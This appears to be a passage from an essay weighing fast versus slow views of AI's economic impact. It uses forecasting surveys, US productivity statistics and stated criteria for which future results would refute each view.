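In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. A threefold speed-up meant that two years would bring as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

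The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups also estimated the chance if AI were to outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Such a result would therefore nearly end their disagreement about AI progress. Neither group thought it would learn much from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. Many respondents already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

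The disagreement about society was much harder to resolve. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. Experts generally thought such a speed-up implied AI with general human abilities, which would greatly change energy use. Superforecasters pointed to physical and technical barriers and to human intervention.

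The exact medians mean little because there were only 18 participants, and some of them disagreed by factors of thousands. METR also found signs that participants had understood the questions differently. But the pattern suggests that better measurements of AI research won't settle the economic dispute, because people who agreed about the research would still disagree about how it would affect the economy.

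A larger survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public directly about growth (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median forecast in every expert group was US GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official forecasts of about 2% or less.

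In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave an average 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can do every job in an automated factory.

| Growth in US GDP if AI progresses rapidly | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Median economist | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Median AI expert | 3.7% | 5.3% |

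Even at the AI experts' higher growth rate, output would double only every 13 years. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculates that annual growth of 3.5% rather than 2.5% would make the economy 25% larger in 2050.

These answers are striking because the scenario assumes nearly everything the fast view claims about AI itself. Robots that can run whole factories would also remove much of the labour shortage that limits growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. Either the economists expect other bottlenecks to be very strong, or they find it hard to imagine growth outside the range they have studied. Their forecasts show that the slow view is more common among economists, but nobody has a record of predicting such an event. The survey will be most useful if the scenario comes true, because the economists' numerical forecasts can then be compared with actual growth.

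### Official productivity figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in that quarter and has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

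AI can't explain all of that improvement, because it began three years before ChatGPT came out. While AI improved, productivity growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), and then to the latest 2.1%. This slowdown is weak evidence against the fast view, since firms may lose output while they reorganise around AI. In manufacturing, where large gains must eventually come if the fast view is right, productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter.

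These figures also measure labour productivity, not TFP, so capital deepening could account for the whole rise from 1.5% to 2.2%. With a capital share of one third, capital per worker would have to grow only about 2 percentage points a year faster to produce that rise. The Tribune also reports that workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation could cause such a fall, but so could a rise in profits for other reasons.

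Revisions to productivity data can be as large as the effects people are looking for. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That 0.2-point change is more than three times the yearly TFP gain that Acemoglu's highest estimate for AI implies.

Noise matters much less for large effects. Suppose annual productivity growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, independently each year. A rise of 2 points in the trend would then stand out after two or three years. A rise of 0.7 points would take about 18 years to stand out, and a rise of 0.2 points would take more than two centuries. If the boom that the fast view forecasts began, official statistics would soon show it, but they can't distinguish a small effect of AI from no effect.

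### Results that should change minds

Supporters of the fast view should give up premise 2 if AI does nearly all the research at several AI companies by 2029 and algorithms are improving no faster two years later. Some have already made dated predictions that others can check. Cunningham and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028.

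Premise 4 would be very doubtful if verified discoveries in a laboratory science stayed at ten times today's level for five years while the time from discovery to sale fell by less than a fifth. The number of new products would matter too, because ten times as many could still reach the market after the same delay. If neither the delay nor the number of products had improved much after 15 years, the fast view would be wrong about that science. This would be true even if regulators were the cause, because the fast view assumes that they will give way.

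Premise 5 would fail most clearly if capable robots cost less than human workers for five years without a large rise in factory construction. That would show that something other than labour was holding back investment.

People who hold the slow view should change their minds about development if, by 2032, regulators have approved a dozen AI-discovered drugs for slow-moving diseases within five years of discovery. One such drug wouldn't be enough, because exceptional cases already exist. Approvals in an emergency shouldn't count either. They should change their minds about the whole economy if TFP grows by more than 3% a year for three years running and the gains extend well beyond AI companies and data centres. If factory capacity doubled within three years in several large countries, that would be equally strong evidence against the slow view.

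A boom would refute different arguments for the slow view depending on how capable the AI behind it was. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that the results wouldn't be normal if companies deployed strong AGI within a decade, so a boom that followed strong AGI would mean they were wrong about how soon anyone could build it. If much weaker AI caused the boom, they would have been wrong about how technologies spread.

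Lasting growth of about 4% a year would be the hardest result to interpret. It would be twice the usual rate and higher than the median economist expects even if AI progresses rapidly, but far below the explosive growth that some supporters of the fast view forecast. Both sides could claim that it supported their view unless they had said beforehand which growth rates would prove them wrong.
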